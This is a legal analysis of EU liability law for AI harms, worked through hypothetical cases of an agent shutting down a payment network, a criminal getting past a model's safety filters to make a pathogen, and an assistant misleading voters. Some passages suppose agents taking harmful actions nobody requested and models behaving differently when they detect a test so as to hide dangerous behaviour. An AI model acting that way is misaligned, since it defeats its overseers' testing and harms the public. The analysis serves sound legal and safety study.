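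The business also has to make up for what the public loses while nature recovers. If a chemical spill leaves a wetland lifeless for ten years, the authority can require the business to improve habitat elsewhere to offset those years, as well as restore the wetland. Nobody receives money for this, because the Environmental Liability Directive gives private parties no right to compensation and doesn't cover personal injury, damage to private property or economic loss.

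A similar law for AI would work fairly well in OUTAGE. Governments could order the company to shut down its agent and then bill the company for their €600 million in emergency costs.

The Environmental Liability Directive might do less in PATHOGEN, because a business doesn't have to bear the costs if it proves that a third party caused the damage despite appropriate safety measures. The developer would blame the criminal and cite its own filters, and the dispute would be over whether those filters were appropriate. The 2024 Directive is stricter here, because Article 13 doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act also contributed to the damage.

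In MANIPULATION, hardly anyone has a claim that others could inherit, take over or bring on their behalf. A consumer organisation cannot bring a redress action instead, because Recital 42 of the Representative Actions Directive requires an existing right to compensation or another remedy. It might still seek an injunction without having to prove loss or carelessness. National law may also let the court order the company to publish a correction.

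An injunction requires an infringement of a listed law, and misleading voters doesn't in itself infringe the 2024 Directive. The AI Act may offer a better basis, because it was due to join the list on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The organisation would still have to find a breach of that act that harms people as consumers, and their complaint is mainly that they were misled as voters. Even a successful action might not end until after polling day.

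Copying the environmental model would also be difficult. The Environmental Liability Directive covers diffuse pollution only where an authority can link the damage to individual businesses, and under Recital 13 the damage should also be "concrete and quantifiable". Biologists can count the fish in a river and estimate how many there would have been without a spill. To measure an AI assistant's effect on an election, an authority would need to know how people would have voted if they had never consulted it.

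## When a model is defective and when it caused the harm

A claimant, whether a widow, a health insurer or a consumer organisation, has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. An engineer's report usually settles both points when the product is a kettle, but in a case about a general-purpose AI model, the two sides would first dispute what the product is.

### Product, component or information

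In PATHOGEN the criminal buys access from the developer, so the product is the developer's own software. If he had instead used a tutoring app that another company built on the same model, the model would be a component. Article 4(4) defines a component as any item, tangible or not, that is "integrated into, or inter-connected with, a product". Under Article 8(1)(b), the model's developer is liable if the model made the app defective and the app maker had built the model into the app or agreed to the connection. The families could claim the full amount from either company and leave the two companies to divide the bill.

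As a component maker, the developer also escapes liability if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the app or from the app maker's instructions. If the app maker removed the developer's filters because students kept complaining about refusals, this defence would probably succeed. It would be much weaker if the developer had sold the app maker a version with the filters off.

Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025), in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*, suggests that a company that adapts a general-purpose model for its own application may have made a substantial modification, in which case Article 8(2) treats it as a manufacturer. But Article 8(2) applies only to changes outside the original manufacturer's control. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) on the developer's servers, and a change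 that the developer authorises stays within its control.

Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform objected that this rule ignores how differently customers deploy the same software (Bertuzzi 2024, *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*).

The harder dispute is over Recital 13's exclusion of information. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), on the horseradish column, matters here mainly for its reasoning. The court reasoned that whether a product is defective depends on its inherent characteristics, such as those related to its presentation and use. The column's advice concerned neither the presentation nor the use of the newspaper. The court treated the advice as a service and the newspaper as merely its medium, and the 1985 Directive did not cover services. The injured reader could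 still have a claim under other rules, such as liability for fault.

An AI developer would argue that its model is also a medium, and that an answer about a disease is as separate from the software as the column was from the printed newspaper. The drafting history gives this argument some support. In the Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the recital described only source code as "pure information". The final recital excludes information in general, along with the content of digital files, which looks like an attempt to write *Krone* into the new law. The developer could also point out that the directive doesn't make a printer liable for a sentence in a textbook, and argue that it would be odd to hold a developer liable for the same sentence on a screen.

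The families can fairly reply that a tendency to give dangerous answers is an inherent characteristic of the model. A model's answers come from its training, and the developer changes them by changing the software, whereas a newspaper's paper and ink stay the same whatever the columnist writes. The families in PATHOGEN also complain that a safety function, refusing to give the information, did not work, rather than that the information was wrong.

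Bertuzzi reports two further answers to the *Krone* argument. One is that the case was about a simple finished product, not a component. The other is that a model could count as a "related service", the directive's term for a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the voice assistant that controls a household appliance. This helps where a company builds the model into something else, but not where the criminal uses the model directly.

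A court need not choose one reading for every case. In OUTAGE, the agent's output consists of commands that other computers carry out without a human reader deciding whether to follow them. The directive already treats a digital file that controls a 3D printer as a product, so it would be strange to exclude an agent's commands because they are text. The information defence is strongest when a chatbot gives an honest user a wrong fact about a home remedy, which is close to the facts of *Krone*. A court could accept the defence there and still reject it in PATHOGEN, where the alleged defect is in the safeguards.

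### The safety that people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is objective, so it doesn't depend on what the particular victim hoped for. Because it refers to the safety people are entitled to expect, the standard shouldn't drop even if surveys showed that most people expected chatbots to be dangerous.

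The court has to consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use and the safety rules that apply to it. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so the developer in PATHOGEN can't rely on a ban on weapons work in its terms of use. A better product also doesn't prove that an earlier one was defective, so if the developer strengthens its filters a week after the attack, the families can't treat the update alone as an admission.

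Article 7 also covers a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union explained in Recital 32 that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. The company in OUTAGE therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody told the agent to shut down a payment network. (Whether anyone could have discovered the flaw is a separate defence.)

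Under another rule, which courts developed for medical devices, a court can find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This rule may be useful for software because copies of a model version are identical, whereas pacemakers from one factory may differ slightly. A finding about one customer's copy should carry over to the rest if they ran with the same filters and settings.

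The court must still decide how safe a general-purpose model ought to be. This is harder than judging a kettle, because people know roughly what a kettle is for and how it can go wrong. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell argues that "reasonably foreseeable use" works poorly for a model with so many possible uses, because its generality makes safety expectations hard to anticipate. The law professor Andrew Tettenborn raised the same problem with Bertuzzi, asking what safety people should be entitled to expect from a program that learns by itself.

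*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, proposes making a single operator strictly liable for high-risk systems, which would avoid the question of defect. Bertolini points out that few victims went to court under the old directive and fewer won. He expects the continued focus on lack of safety to cause trouble for AI claimants too, and he is probably right about that. The families in PATHOGEN would be far better off if they didn't have to prove a defect, but a developer would then also have to pay for misuse that no reasonable safeguard could have stopped.

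### Criminal use and failed safeguards

The developer in PATHOGEN would argue that nobody can reasonably foresee mass murder as a use of its product. Recital 31 extends foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and its examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. Recital 46 is narrower, describing foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The preamble to the 1985 Directive, which the court quoted in *VI v KRONE* (2021), also excluded unreasonable misuse, so a kitchen knife used to commit murder isn't defective for that reason.

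But the reference to lawful behaviour appears in the explanation of the presumption for obvious malfunctions, not in the explanation of the defect test. Foreseeable use is also only one of the circumstances a court must consider under Article 7. Recital 55 is more helpful to the families. It gives the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, and treats such a vulnerability as a possible defect. Hacking is normally a crime, so a criminal's involvement can't by itself rule out a defect.

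The developer also foresaw this misuse, since it trained the model to refuse such requests and built filters against them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend mainly on what a system is for, while its rules for systemic-risk models address dangers from a model's capabilities, whatever its intended use.

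A door lock is a better comparison than a knife, because people buy locks to resist illegal acts such as burglary. Under Article 7(2)(i), if a product is one "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", such as a smoke alarm, the court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The provision fits a safety filter better than the whole model, because most people use a model to write emails or check code. Still, if a filter is one of the product's components, its failure can make the whole product defective.

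So a failed safeguard can be the defect, but a single failure doesn't prove one, because no safeguard works every time. Suppose the filter stops 999 out of every 1,000 attempts to obtain dangerous help. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts then has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts are independent. In court, the developer would cite the 99.9% success rate, and the families would respond with the 63% figure. The families might do better to argue that the public can expect a developer to notice an account with hundreds of blocked requests and close it.

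Timing would also matter, because a hosted model stays within the developer's control. The families would have a strong case if researchers had published a way around the filters in March and it still worked in June, but a much weaker one if the criminal had found a new method himself the night before.

Once the families have proved a defect that contributed to the deaths, the criminal's guilt doesn't reduce what they can recover from the developer under Article 13(1). Even if a judge considered the criminal 99% to blame, the developer would owe each family the full amount. National law may let the developer pursue the criminal for a contribution, though he is unlikely to have the money. Recital 55 justifies the rule as consumer protection. Without the rule, the families would bear the part of the loss that they couldn't collect from the criminal.

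Kierans and colleagues describe a similar rule in the nuclear industry, where an operator remains liable for harm caused by third parties if the operator's security was inadequate. A victim's own fault, by contrast, can reduce or eliminate the award under Article 13(2).

The directive doesn't define causation, so the developer could make one last argument, that under national law a deliberate massacre breaks the chain of causation between a faulty filter and the deaths. Courts should be slow to accept this. If every deliberate crime broke the chain, Article 13(1) would not help victims in the hacking case that Recital 55 uses as its example.

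### Getting the evidence

The developer holds the evidence about the safeguards. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant material. The families in PATHOGEN would want the criminal's conversations with the model, the filter's records, pre-release test results and any warnings from staff. Under Recital 42, a court can also require the defendant to create new documents that compile or classify the existing evidence, which is important when there are several million lines of logs.

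The order must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can restrict access to trade secrets. Courts have another reason to be careful here, because the conversations may contain information that should not be in a public court file.

The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the criminal also used a rival company's model, the families can't use Article 9 to get that company's logs unless they sue it too. They also can't use Article 9 to get evidence from a laptop in police custody.

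Article 10 contains five presumptions, each of which relieves the claimant of proving a defect or a causal link directly. The defendant can rebut any of them.

| What the claimant has to establish | What the court presumes | Use in PATHOGEN |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Strong if the developer holds back its logs |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the risk of this damage | Defect | Depends on how courts classify the AI Act's duties |
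| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect | Weak, because the use was criminal |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect | Causal link | Weak, because there are few similar cases |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Probably the families' best route |

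The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. OUTAGE fits the presumption of defectiveness quite well. If a company buys an agent to schedule maintenance and the agent shuts down a payment network, anyone can see that something went wrong without understanding the agent's code.

The presumption for excessive difficulty is the one most obviously written with AI in mind, since Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity. A claimant must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI system works. The claimant must also show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can contest all of this, including the difficulty.

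Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna and former member of the EU's expert group on liability, told Bertuzzi that the provision was a "loose cnanon", because it is hard to predict how national courts will use it. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell doubts that the rules on disclosure and presumptions suit general-purpose models, partly because some of those rules rely on the AI Act's high-risk category. The objection about that category applies to the withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive, but not to Articles 9 and 10 of the 2024 Directive, which cover any product and do not mention the category.

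### Whether a breach of the AI Act counts

A court must also presume a defect if the product does not comply with "mandatory product safety requirements" intended to protect against the risk of the damage that the victim suffered. Suppose a regulator finds that the developer in PATHOGEN breached its duties for systemic-risk models by never properly testing whether its model could help with biological weapons. The families would want the court to presume a defect from that finding alone.

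The developer would answer that these are not product safety requirements. EU product safety law normally sets essential requirements for a product, leaves the details to technical standards, and presumes that products that meet the standards comply. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that the AI Act's rules for high-risk *systems* follow this pattern. The duties for general-purpose *models* are in a separate part of the act and mostly require actions from the company, such as running evaluations and reporting incidents. They don't specify how safe the finished model must be. The developer could add that "systemic risk" concerns large-scale effects on the Union market, not injury to any one person.

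The families could reply that the duties are mandatory and apply to something that companies put on the market. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the AI Act as a product regulation that reaches the model, and reports that the Commission's guidelines treat offering access through an API, a connection between programs, as placing a model on the market. The definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and safety. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only providers of systemic-risk models have substantial risk-management duties. Those duties presumably exist to prevent disasters like PATHOGEN. Recital 46 mentions the EU's general product safety regulation as only one example of a source of safety requirements.

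No court has settled the point, but the families have the better argument where the developer failed to reduce a known risk or to secure the model against theft and tampering. Those duties concern the safety of the model itself, even if they are worded as instructions to a company. A late report about an earlier incident fits the text less well, and a missing summary of copyrighted training data is unrelated to protecting people from disease.

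If the families lose this argument, they can still use the breach as evidence of a defect. Article 7 requires the court to consider all the circumstances, and a company that skipped a compulsory test will have trouble persuading a judge that its model was as safe as people were entitled to expect. But the families would then have to prove the defect themselves or use another presumption.

Claimants can't yet rely on the high-risk rules, which look much more like ordinary product safety law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay matters more for OUTAGE than for PATHOGEN, because critical infrastructure is one of the high-risk areas.

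### The chance that the model made the difference

Even a badly defective model may not have caused the harm, since the criminal might have succeeded with textbooks and a search engine. Nobody can rerun the attack without the model, so the court has to work with probabilities.

Suppose an attacker of this kind has a 2% chance of success without the model's help and a 6% chance with it. Of 1,000 such attackers, 20 would succeed without help and 60 with it. If the help never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, 20 of those 60 would have succeeded anyway, and the other 40 would have failed without the model. A court that knows only that this attack succeeded should therefore put the chance that it would have failed without the model at 40 in 60, or 67%.

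If the model multiplies the attacker's chance of success by *R*, the probability that it made the difference is 1 − 1/*R*. Here *R* is 3. The probability exceeds 50% only if the model more than doubles the attacker's chance of success, and reaches 90% only if the model multiplies that chance by at least ten.

In ordinary language, something with a 67% chance of being true is likely. The directive doesn't define "likely", but if it means more probable than not, the families have shown enough for the presumption. Without the presumption, they must meet the national standard of proof, which according to Recital 48 often requires a high degree of probability. A judge who required close to 90% would dismiss the claim.

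The case could therefore depend on whether the judge accepts that proof is excessively difficult. The families' main problem is that they can't know what the criminal would have done without the AI, rather than that they can't explain its inner workings. Article 10(4) refers to difficulties arising "in particular" from technical or scientific complexity, which leaves room for other kinds, but a strict judge might say that every victim of a crime faces the families' difficulty.

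Neither standard works very well over many cases. If developers faced claims over all 60 successful attacks, they would pay for all of them under the "likely" standard, including the 20 that would have happened anyway. If courts required a 90% probability that the model made the attack possible, developers would pay for none, even though their models made 40 possible. Awarding each family 67% of its loss would, on average, match total payments to the harm the models caused, but Recital 23 calls for full compensation of material losses.

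The simple calculation also overlooks that the families have to connect the deaths to the *defect*, not just to the model. The right comparison is therefore with the same model with adequate safeguards. Adequate filters might have blocked the most dangerous answers but still let the criminal ask about ordinary biology, and those answers alone might have raised his chances from 2% to 5%. The defect would then have raised them only from 5% to 6%, and the chance that it made the difference falls to 17%. If he would otherwise have used a rival's model and had a 4% chance with that, the figure is 33%. To win on this point, the developer would have to argue that its filters hardly mattered, which is awkward because it advertises them.

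A court can start from the average and adjust it to the evidence in the case. If the criminal's notes show that he was stuck for six months and got past the problem on the day the model answered him, the court can put the probability well above 67%. If he had finished his preparations before he opened an account, the probability should be close to zero.

### Evidence from a laboratory trial

Experiments can give a court some idea of how much models help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing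 a virus.

Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The difference is far too small to show that the models hindered people. Hong and colleagues later pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A 1.4-fold increase gives a probability of 1 − 1/1.4, or about 29%, that the model made the difference, which isn't "likely" in any ordinary sense of the word. The figure is 62% at the top of the interval, and at the bottom the models made success less likely. The researchers also calculated an 85.5% probability that models help with a typical task. That figure doesn't measure how often the help decides the outcome, though a claimant's lawyer might quote it.

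The trial doesn't support the more sophisticated argument that the effects multiply because an attacker has to complete several tasks. If they did, a 1.4-fold gain on each of three tasks would make success at all three about 2.7 times as likely, which would raise the probability of causation to 64%. For the three core tasks together, the same statistical method estimated only a 1.32-fold gain, which gives a probability of 24%, and that estimate was also very uncertain.

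The 29% figure is not a reliable answer for PATHOGEN. The trial used mid-2025 models, which newer ones have surpassed, and it measured laboratory tasks, not attacks. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. So few of them finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

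The design favours claimants in one respect, because the models ran without safety classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous requests) and the comparison group had no models. It therefore measures how much an unfiltered model helps beyond what the internet provides, rather than how much of that help a working filter would have prevented. The developer's tests with and without its safeguards could be much closer to the evidence the court needs, and the families could request them under Article 9.

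### Small effects on many people

The same arithmetic works against people whose risk rose, but only slightly. In MANIPULATION, suppose that 300,000 of the assistant's ten million users would have been diagnosed with an anxiety disorder during the election year anyway, and that the assistant's answers caused another 10,000 cases. The chance that any one of these 310,000 patients is ill because of the assistant is about 3%.

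A statistician with good data could be confident that the assistant had made 10,000 people ill. But almost none of those people could show that it was a likely cause of their own illness, so the presumption for difficult cases wouldn't help. One finding about one attack could support thousands of claims in PATHOGEN, whereas each patient in MANIPULATION needs separate proof. Only a few patients are likely to have it, such as someone whose conversations and medical records show the illness developing week by week.

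## The defence that nobody could have known

A claimant who proves a defect, damage and a causal link can still lose if the manufacturer proves one of the exemptions in Article 11 of the 2024 Directive. AI developers are most likely to try the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), under which a company is not liable if no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced accessible knowledge. In practice, the defence excuses less than it might seem to for large models, whose behaviour developers can't fully explain. The leading courts have read it strictly, and the new rules make it harder to use for software that a company can still update.

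The defence came out of an argument in the 1970s. According to the English judgment *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001), which traces the drafting history of the 1985 Directive, the European Commission first proposed making producers liable even for defects they could not have known about. The EU's Economic and Social Committee warned in 1979 that such risks would be expensive to insure and that the cost might discourage innovation. The Commission wrote later that year that consumers would have to bear the risk of the unknown if producers were not liable for such defects. The 1985 Directive gave producers the defence but allowed each Member State to remove it.

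The judgment also quotes the legal scholar Simon Whittaker's example of what the defence is for, in which a drug company doesn't test for a side effect because nobody has any reason to think the drug could cause it.

### Hidden defects and later defects

Article 11(1)(c) contains a different defence, for defects that arose after release. A kettle maker could use it if a repair shop had damaged the wiring, by arguing that the kettle was safe when it left the factory. A company that relies on the development-risk defence instead accepts that the flaw existed at release and argues that nobody could have found it. The later-defect defence is also easier to prove, because the company only has to show that its account is probable.

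Article 11(2) largely removes the later-defect defence for software that the manufacturer still controls, and for related services and substantial modifications. If the company in OUTAGE sends out an update in May that makes a careful agent reckless, it can't escape liability by proving that the agent was safe in January. The same applies if the agent becomes reckless by learning from its work, because Recital 50 mentions machine-learning algorithms alongside updates.

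A developer that lets customers download a model has slightly more scope to defend itself. If a customer retrains a copy to remove its safeguards, the developer can argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. But under the Directive, control includes modifications that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", so a licence that expressly allows retraining could weaken this argument. The Directive doesn't settle whether a general permission to retrain counts as consent to removing the safeguards, and a court might hesitate to treat it that way.

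Article 11(2) restricts only the later-defect defence, so the company in OUTAGE can still argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw in its May update.

### The knowledge that counts

The main authority on the development-risk defence is the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Under the British statute, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this turned no-fault liability back into liability for negligence, because a company could escape liability by taking the usual precautions in its industry. The court dismissed the case, partly because the Commission could not point to any British judgment that read the statute that way. It also explained what the defence requires.

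The court looks at the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge in any sector, not at industry practice, and presumes that the manufacturer was informed of it. This could be a problem for AI companies, whose products work in industries they may know little about. Suppose thousands of household agents respond to a fall in electricity prices by switching on appliances at the same moment, and the grid fails. The agents' developer may never have thought of this, but power engineers know that sudden changes in demand can destabilise a grid, and their knowledge would count against the developer.

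The company has to prove that no accessible knowledge would have allowed anyone to discover the defect. A claimant may be able to rebut this with a single paper. Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General (an independent adviser to the court) in the British case, thought that one scientific opinion was enough to make a risk foreseeable, even if no other expert shared it.

The knowledge must have been accessible, however. Tesauro thought it unreasonable, for example, to expect a European manufacturer to know about an article that a researcher in Manchuria published in a local Chinese journal that never leaves the region. The court agreed that accessibility matters but left the details to national courts. The example now offers AI companies little help, because much AI safety research appears online and a company whose own model can translate Chinese would have trouble arguing that it couldn't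 read a paper.

Unpublished research is harder to classify. Mr Justice Burton, who decided the English blood case, suggested that research kept inside a company might be a better example of inaccessible knowledge than the Manchurian journal, although he didn't have to decide the point. On that view, if a rival had seen the same failure in its own agent and told nobody, the company in OUTAGE could still use the defence.

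A company shouldn't be able to use this defence if its own unpublished research had revealed the defect. It might cite Recital 52, which says that a company's actual knowledge is not the test. But that rule is meant to stop companies from pleading ignorance, and a company's own files are plainly accessible to it. Claimants could ask for those files under the disclosure rules.

Private knowledge could also make the defence available to one defendant but not another. If a flaw in a model appeared only in the developer's logs, a company that built the model into its app might have the defence even though the developer did not.

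### How long a company has to keep looking

Under the 1985 Directive, the defence depended only on what was known when the producer released the product. The 2024 version adds the period in which the product was "within the manufacturer's control". Suppose the agent in OUTAGE goes on sale in January 2027, researchers publish its flaw in June, and the outage happens in September. The company could escape liability under the old rule because nobody could have found the flaw in January, but the defence should fail under the new one.

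Article 11(1)(e) joins the two periods with "or", so the company could still argue that proving either one is enough, and choose January. But that reading would make adding the period of control pointless, since a company would nearly always choose the date of release. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which supports the stricter reading that the defect must have stayed undiscoverable throughout that period.

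The stricter reading would make the defence almost useless for hosted software if knowledge gained from the accident counted. A company usually still controls a hosted model after an accident, and the accident will often reveal the defect. Courts will probably consider only what people could have discovered before the damage happened, although the directive doesn't say so. Under that approach, if a flaw injures people over several months, the company might have a defence against someone injured in April but not against someone injured in August.

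### A known danger that no test can find

Courts have disagreed about a manufacturer that knows some of its products are dangerous but can't tell which ones.

In June 1990, a nine-year-old German girl was fetching mineral water from her parents' cellar when a bottle exploded and damaged her left eye. The bottler refilled about 15,000 bottles an hour. Workers checked them by eye at several points, a machine shone light through the base and mouth, and a chamber tested each bottle at a higher pressure than its contents would exert. The lower courts dismissed the girl's claim because no inspection system could find every hairline crack.

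Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) reversed that decision in *VI ZR 158/94* (1995). People had long known that a tiny crack could make such a bottle explode, so the danger was not a development risk, even if nobody could have found the crack in this bottle. The court limited the defence to dangers in a product's design and refused it for manufacturing faults in single items. Austria's Supreme Court (OGH, 1997) reached a similar result in a case about a bottle cap that flew off when someone opened it. It asked whether anyone could have recognised the danger of that feature when the bottle went on sale.

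The English case involved 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Specialists had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood was infected, and they estimated the share in the United Kingdom at between 1% and 3%. The National Blood Authority argued that it could not identify the infected bags. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains that Burton rejected the defence because the risk was known, even though the infection could go undetected in a particular bag. Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* says that a producer that knew or ought to have known of possible contamination supplied the product "at its own risk".

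A Dutch court had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier. A patient received HIV-infected blood during heart surgery, from a donor who had caught the virus too recently for any test to detect it. The Amsterdam court found the blood defective because the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV, but it allowed the defence because the virus was undetectable, and dismissed the claim. According to the British Institute of International and Comparative Law's summary, *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)*, the dismissal was wrong. Burton was unsure whether the parties had argued the point.

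The German and English approach is more convincing. If a manufacturer could escape liability whenever its best checks missed a familiar fault, the victim would again lose because the manufacturer had been careful. But the Dutch approach has some basis in the text. The test is whether anyone could discover "the defect", and a reader could easily take that to mean the defect in the bag of blood that reached the patient.

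None of these rulings binds the courts of other Member States, and the Court of Justice has not settled the disagreement. The 2024 text refers to discovering "defectiveness" instead of "the existence of the defect", but either side could argue that the new word supports its reading. Eversheds Sutherland describes the new test as specific to the product and defect in question, which is closer to the Dutch approach.

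### A model that passed its tests

Identical copies of a model share the same flaws, so a model's failure usually comes from its design. The German rule that bars the defence for faults in single items therefore wouldn't apply, and an AI developer could at least raise the defence. The dispute would be over which kinds of behaviour people already knew to expect.

Suppose the agent in OUTAGE passed all its tests and worked for eight months without incident. Then one afternoon, a rare combination of error messages leads every copy to shut down the systems it is maintaining.

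The injured people would argue that the danger was known. Some system cards, the reports AI developers publish on a model's tests and risks, describe models taking harmful steps that nobody requested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by a large group of experts, warns that tests done before release can miss dangerous capabilities. On this view, the company sold an agent it knew might do serious damage, much as the blood authority supplied blood it knew might carry hepatitis.

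The company would reply that nobody knew about this particular failure. Everyone knows that AI can behave unexpectedly, just as new medicines can have unknown side effects. If such general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, no AI developer could ever use it. The European Parliament and Council kept the defence when they rewrote the law with AI in mind, so they presumably expected it to succeed sometimes.

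The company is right that a vague warning can't be enough. But the knowledge doesn't have to be exact, because in the bottle and blood cases people knew what kind of flaw to expect and what harm it would do, but not which bottle or bag was affected. A later German ruling, reproduced by Burckhardt (2013), refers to the general risk of a fault that comes with the chosen design, not the specific fault that did the harm.

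In OUTAGE, the defence probably depends on whether people knew that agents with this kind of access sometimes disable the systems they are working on. If they did, the defence should fail under the German and English approach, even though nobody knew which error messages would cause the failure. Under both approaches, a published report of the exact sequence of messages would defeat the defence, but a warning that software can contain bugs would not.

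### What clean test results prove

The company would also rely on its test results. Suppose it ran 100,000 simulated maintenance jobs without a failure. If those jobs resembled real ones, the company could be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about three in 100,000. At that rate, customers who give the agent a million jobs a month could still see about 30 failures each month.

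The company would need to run about three million test jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once. That might be expensive, but the defence depends on what the state of knowledge allowed, regardless of what the company could afford. Tesauro expected producers to respond to foreseeable risks by doing more experiments and research or by taking out insurance.

If the agent behaves differently when it detects a test, more tests wouldn't help, and three million clean results might show only that it behaves well in a simulation. The company's best argument is therefore that a reliable method for finding the flaw may not have existed. But the International AI Safety Report also warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use. The company would have to argue that its tests could not reveal the danger, and the claimants would ask why it then relied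 on them. A court that followed the Amsterdam ruling could accept the defence, but under the German and English approach the company sold the agent at its own risk.

The first developer whose model concealed dangerous behaviour during tests, before anyone had described the problem, would have had a much better claim to the defence than a developer that releases a model after years of published research on the subject.

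The problem is similar in PATHOGEN if the criminal gets past the safeguards with a method that he invented the night before. The developer would say that nobody could have tested for an unknown method. The families would say that researchers keep finding new ways around such safeguards, so the weakness was known even if this method wasn't. The families have the better argument on the defence, but the court will consider it only if they have already persuaded it that the failure made the model defective.

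### Designs that can develop unexpected behaviour

Claimants could also rely on Recital 32, which keeps manufacturers liable when a product designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour causes harm. On a broad reading, AI developers would have no development-risk defence for such behaviour.

That reading goes too far. Recital 32 helps explain how courts assess defects, and a recital can't remove a defence that Article 11 grants without any exception for AI. When the European Parliament and Council wanted to remove a defence for software, they did so expressly in Article 11(2), which covers only later defects.

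The recital still helps claimants because it affects how they can describe the defect. They could say that the agent in OUTAGE was defective because its design left it free to take hazardous actions in unfamiliar situations, and that its reaction to the error messages was one result. Experts could have recognised that defect before release, even though nobody could have predicted what happened that afternoon. The company would say that the defect was the reaction itself. Recital 32 favours the claimants' description because it calls for a design that prevents hazardous behaviour.

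One objection to relying so heavily on published warnings is that developers might publish less. A system card that describes a risk can help a claimant defeat the defence, and under Recital 31 the warning does not make a defective product safe. But publishing less would help a developer only if nobody else had published the same finding, and its internal results would still be open to disclosure. The AI Act also requires some developers to assess and report risks.

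### Which states keep the defence

The answer also depends on the country, because Article 18 lets Member States remove the development-risk defence. This is an exception to the general ban on stricter national rules.

A state that already excludes the defence can keep its exclusion if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It doesn't have to justify the exclusion or limit it to certain products. Burton's judgment names Luxembourg and Finland as the states that had excluded the defence by 2001. The law firm Jones Day reports that Finland's draft law still excludes the defence, while Sweden and Germany proposed to keep it so that insurance prices stay predictable and companies have reason to innovate.

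| State | Treatment of the defence | Where the rule appears |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Excluded | Draft law, as of June 2026 |
| Luxembourg | Excluded | Law under the 1985 Directive |
| Hungary | Limited for pharmaceuticals | Law implementing the 2024 Directive |
| Germany | Kept | Government bill; parliament later changed only the disclosure rules |
| Sweden | Kept | Legislative proposal |

Spain and France, which had made little progress on their new laws by November, also have partial exclusions under the old rules. Spain excludes the defence for food and medicines, and France excludes it for products derived from the human body, but neither exclusion covers AI.

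Finland's approach would help people injured by a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. If OUTAGE injured one person in Helsinki and another in Stockholm, and each claim fell under local law, the company could use the defence only against the person in Stockholm. Jones Day warns that such differences could encourage claimants to choose the most favourable court and could distort competition.

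Finland can probably "maintain" its exclusion for software, although a developer might argue that it cannot, because it was unclear whether software counted as a product under the 1985 Directive. Article 18(1) describes existing exclusions as covering knowledge during the period of the manufacturer's control, although that period was not part of the old defence. The European Parliament and Council evidently expected old exclusions to carry over to the new version of the defence, and probably also to the products it now covers.

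### Excluding the defence for frontier models

A state that now has the defence can no longer abolish it for all products. Under Article 18(3), a new exclusion of the defence must be limited to specific categories of products, serve a public interest and be proportionate. Recital 59 gives public policy, public security and public health as examples.

Frontier models could probably meet these conditions. The AI Act already defines general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, so a state could use that category. Preventing mass deaths or the failure of hospitals and payment systems is a matter of public health and public security. The legislature would have to say whether the exclusion also covers products that other companies build on these models. Otherwise, a developer could lose the defence while the maker of an app that uses its model keeps it.

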